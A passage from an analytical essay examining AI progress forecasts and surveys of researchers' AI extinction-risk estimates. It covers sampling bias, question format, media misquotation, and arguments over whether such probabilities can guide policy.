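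In the charts that Grace and colleagues publish, the pooled forecast for this milestone falls after HLMI, so later than 2047. The same respondents expected AI to write fiction that could make the *New York Times* best-seller list within ten years, well over a decade before it could solve a major open problem. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, came in November 2026. Whether it strictly meets the condition about human input depends on how much people guided the work, but respondents had expected the milestone to be more than twenty years away.

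In 2025, LEAP asked its experts a similar question, about how likely it was that someone would solve a Millennium Prize problem with AI by 2040. A quarter of them said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more. A common way to score such forecasts is to square their distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens, so lower scores are better. If someone does solve a problem this way by 2040, a 30% forecast will score 0.49 and an 81% forecast about 0.04. But a person who says 81% to every question would get the same 0.04, so one event can't identify the better forecasters.

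The panel's forecasts about software were low too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

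Pooled forecasts haven't always underestimated AI progress. At the start of 2025 the group AI Digest collected predictions for that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares them with the results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarizes the combined forecast as "about right on benchmarks", too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These questions were easier in some ways, because a benchmark has a known score and usually a visible trend, and a year leaves little time for surprises. The participants had also chosen to forecast, whereas AI Impacts invites researchers who may never have thought about most of its questions.

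Forecasts on the platform Metaculus also support pooling. Alexander cites an analysis of 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, in which the site's pooled forecasts clearly beat a simple statistical rule, though by a smaller margin than on its questions in general. Pooling can therefore provide real information about AI when the question is precise and the date is near, but this is weaker support for a pooled forecast of a date 24 years away.

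### From missed milestones to the 2047 date

Although many tasks arrived early, the respondents who gave the earliest dates were not consistently more accurate than the median. They were closer on essays, code and mathematics but further off on *Angry Birds* and laundry, where even the median date proved too early. With hundreds of answers to each question, someone will always be nearly right. The survey cannot show whether the same people are right repeatedly, because each respondent in 2023 gave dates for only four of the 39 tasks. LEAP can eventually build such track records, because its panelists keep answering.

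The misses are also weaker evidence about HLMI than they seem, because HLMI covers *every* task and so arrives only when the slowest one does. Early success in mathematics and programming doesn't change the date if the last task machines master is, say, rewiring an old house. The 2047 date also doesn't rule out a much earlier arrival, since the same pooled curve gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

People who have watched AI beat their short-range forecasts don't necessarily predict early dates for long-range milestones. In the same spring 2026 survey, LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, their median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition covered only non-physical work, a lower bar than HLMI, but requiring a majority of the panel to agree could add some years.

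Alexander warns against correcting such dates for a suspected bias. People who think experts fall for hype will move the date later, and people who think experts cling to the status quo will move it earlier, with both believing they are being careful. In 2023, Alexander advised planning for transformative AI in 10 to 40 years, with a wide margin on either side, because saying only "we don't know" lets everyone assume whatever suits them. Recorded errors are better grounds for a correction than a suspected bias, though, and for work done on a computer, the errors since 2022 have been mostly in one direction.

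How far that should move the HLMI date depends on whether progress on some tasks speeds up the rest. AI research is the most important case, since machines that could do it might also speed up robotics. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave about an even chance that one argument for such a speedup is broadly correct, namely that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Yet the pooled forecast still puts machines able to replace AI researchers after HLMI, the same odd order that Karnofsky noticed in 2016. If AI research is among the earlier jobs that machines can take over, then even if robots are still bad at folding laundry at that point, the 2047 date is probably too late.

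## The case that extinction-risk medians are too weak to guide policy

Events can show that a forecast about poker or mathematics was wrong, but they can do little to test a 5% chance of human extinction, because someone who says 5% and someone who says one in a million both expect humanity to survive. Anyone deciding how much to trust the figure therefore has to consider who gave it and what they based it on. Many people have also seen the survey's risk figures only in altered form.

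### From the survey to the headlines

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin asked *New York Times* readers whether they would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They reported that the 2022 AI Impacts survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers", and that half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. A month later, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark compared the risk to an asteroid instead. He wrote twice that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and left out disempowerment.

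The 700 people were everyone who answered any part of the survey. As Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* points out, only 162 answered the version of the extinction question about human inability to control AI, and 81 of them gave 10% or more. Another 149 answered the more general version, where the median was 5%. Neither essay mentioned that 83% of the researchers invited did not take part.

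Some critics divided the 149 or 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited and wrongly concluded that only 3% or 4% had responded. The response rate was 17%, but most respondents never saw those questions because the survey assigned questions at random. The 162 are still a fair sample of all respondents, though a small one, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The gap between "5%" and "half say 10%" is also smaller than it looks. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that the medians for the two versions of the question might differ only because different people answered them and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The larger 2023 sample supports the second reason. Grace and colleagues report that 47% gave at least 10% on the general version and 51% on the version about control. Hardly anyone answers between 5% and 10%,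 so a four-point difference in these shares doubled the median.

Gizmodo's article on the 2023 results, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presented the median answer as the researchers' shared view. It also described the danger as AI becoming "uncontrollable", although the question about control was the one with the 10% median. Katja Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that talk of extinction can mislead here. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those.

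Older figures have also stayed in use. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the 2022 finding that 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It places this beside remarks from 2024, when AI Impacts had already published the lower 2023 figure of 38%.

By September 2026, the press was also quoting individuals' estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton puts the odds of AI causing extinction at 10% to 20%. These estimates come only from people who chose to announce a number, so they can't show what researchers in general think, whereas a survey can if the people who answer it resemble those who don't.

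### Who answered and who stayed away

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objects that some require respondents to assume HLMI will exist. The direct questions about extinction don't require this, but their medians are at least as high. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism that would cause it.

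Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences. She ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her, and she suspects the sample has too few busy, senior people. She is right about that, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the people invited overall. But 59% of those who did respond gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Years in the field mattered more. Among respondents with at least 20 years, the share was 48%, so that group's median was below 5%.

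Grace responds that few people could have joined or avoided the survey because of their views on extinction. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so the extinction questions didn't drive many away. In 2022, however, only 73% finished. She also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample.

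This is good evidence that people devoted to AI safety did not create the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about skeptics who stayed away, as Dietterich did. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Many of them probably left for reasons unrelated to skepticism, and extinction didn't come up until the third page. But if all of them would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, including them would lower the share of answers at 5% or above from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop below 5%.

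A similar sum covers everyone who was invited. Among respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5% and 42.2% gave less. If people in the more worried group were r times as likely to answer as the others, the two groups among all invited researchers stand in the ratio 57.8/r to 42.2. The median falls below 5% when the worried group is the smaller one:

57.8/r < 42.2, so r > 1.37

The overall response rate was 15%, and worried researchers would be overrepresented if, for example, about 17% of them answered and 13% of the others. Gaps of this size are ordinary. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. But opinions about risk could have affected who responded only if people guessed the subject from a vague invitation or recognized the organizers. In 2022, Grace tried different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic change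 in the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to respond, which biases the results toward lower risk estimates, because respondents who had studied there had a median of 10% on the extinction questions.

The true median could well be below 5%. A 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, which Grace and colleagues cite for comparison, had a response rate of about 20% and a median probability of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. It is much harder to attribute all of the concern to differences in who responded. If only one in ten invited researchers put the risk at 5% or more, they would have to have been about 12 times as likely to respond as everyone else to produce the survey's result.

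### What an answer of 5% means

Grace's defense of the sample also gives a reason to doubt the median. If people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

An experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023 strengthens this worry. College graduates estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median answer of 5%. When asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

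*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, an online critique of LEAP, cites this experiment as proof that question format can bias answers enormously. One of LEAP's researchers replied that the experiment shows a specific difficulty in measuring very low probabilities, and that the panel is running its own tests of question format.

Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something tiny. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny numbers. She says she knows of only one study with this result, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are better.

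Her last point is fair, because the lightning example may have lowered people's estimates just as a percentage scale raises them. The argument about rounding is weaker, since it applies equally to the college graduates, whose median was also 5% until the format changed. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI had a higher median, 9%, on the extinction questions. Still, AI Impacts could test whether the format affects researchers too by giving half of its next sample the "1 in X" version.

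Another survey seems to contradict the 5% median. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in summer 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4.0% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

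The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. When Grace and colleagues asked the AI Impacts respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario.

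O'Donovan and colleagues show that the 5% median doesn't mean extinction dominates researchers' thinking, but they don't estimate the risk themselves. Their sample isn't clearly better than the AI Impacts one either, since they offered no payment and their analysis included about 4% of those invited. They also object to the AI Impacts approach, which they say treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain those researchers are.

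### The argument against any such number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government must justify its restrictions to citizens with reasons they could accept. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may not share the government's fears. A probability alone does not give them such a reason, even if it comes from a survey with a perfect sample and a perfectly worded question. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence.

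The evidence could come from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to estimate how likely it is that someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

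Theory can sometimes substitute for past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size rises. No comparable model exists for technology or politics. Without past cases or theory, a forecaster can offer only personal judgment, and the only reason left to trust it would be a good record on other questions.

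Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can establish skill at rare events, and illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event. G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so G will call a one-in-a-million risk a 1% risk. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. G therefore differs from F on only one event in a hundred, and on those by less than a percentage point. Under squared-distance scoring, known as the Brier score, G's average loss is around 0.01³, or one in a million. Chance makes individual scores vary far more than that, so the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is around

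N ≈ 1/0.01⁶ = 1,000,000,000,000

Under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it is about a hundred million.

These numbers are so large partly because of the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If those questions covered only events rarer than 1%, about a thousand would be enough, which is a long but feasible test. But a forecaster who passed it on floods and bank failures might still be poor at judging an event with no precedent, so the missing reference class remains the more serious problem.

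Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that most respondents share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect such a bias among AI researchers, who often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and among forecasters, whose community overlaps with groups worried about existential risk. In other fields, results would eventually expose a shared bias. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that merely pool researchers' answers.

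### A tournament that changed few minds

If careful argument could produce a trustworthy figure, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 should have produced one. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts and superforecasters for months, let them read each other's reasoning and paid them for persuading others. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, nearly a fiftyfold difference. The institute wrote in its report, as quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor, that "few minds were changed".

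The experts' median is also imprecise because the groups were small. Grace and colleagues give its 95% confidence interval as 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The tournament asked about extinction alone, so its 3% isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 5%, which includes disempowerment.

In a follow-up study, the institute paired people who were worried about AI with skeptics and found that much of their disagreement came from basic differences in worldview. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the institute before moving to Metaculus, doesn't see this as a reason to discard the numbers. Hickman expects people with different information and experience to disagree, and compares a crowd's forecast to a model that combines many smaller models. But when one group's median is eight times the other's, the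 combined figure depends heavily on how many people from each group the organizers invite.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more weight on the superforecasters, if on anyone, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform subject experts. Recent forecasts about AI give little reason to prefer either group, since LEAP's experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on software tasks by about the same amount. Even if one group were consistently better at such questions, that would only show that it understood the speed of AI progress. It could still be wrong about whether very capable AI would kill people.

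### Deciding without a trusted number

Hickman argues that people who refuse to give probabilities are still guessing. Calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" is also a forecast, in words that different people read differently. When people give numbers, others can also see how they would change their minds. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. A large AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second had expected the attack and barely changes theirs.

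The example contains a mistake, since a person with those starting beliefs could raise their estimate to one in ten thousand at most. But the mistake supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if both people had said only "very unlikely". Still, numbers don't guarantee that people understand each other. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

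The gap between the XPT groups also does not settle what a government should do. With about eight billion people alive, a 3% risk of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% risk to about 30 million. A policymaker who accepted either figure would treat AI as an emergency. The dispute is therefore about whether to accept such figures, and what to do if not.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The commenter adds that governments should also check that their policies would work if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's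 freedom. That is a principle about government rather than a finding about AI, and someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else could put the burden on the companies.

Another reader argues that better forecasting would not show how much a policy would change the risk, which a government needs to know to judge the policy. For asteroids, scientists can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. AI Impacts' extinction questions don't specify what respondents should assume about future laws or safety work. One researcher may answer 5% because she expects strict regulation to succeed, and another because she thinks regulation is unnecessary.
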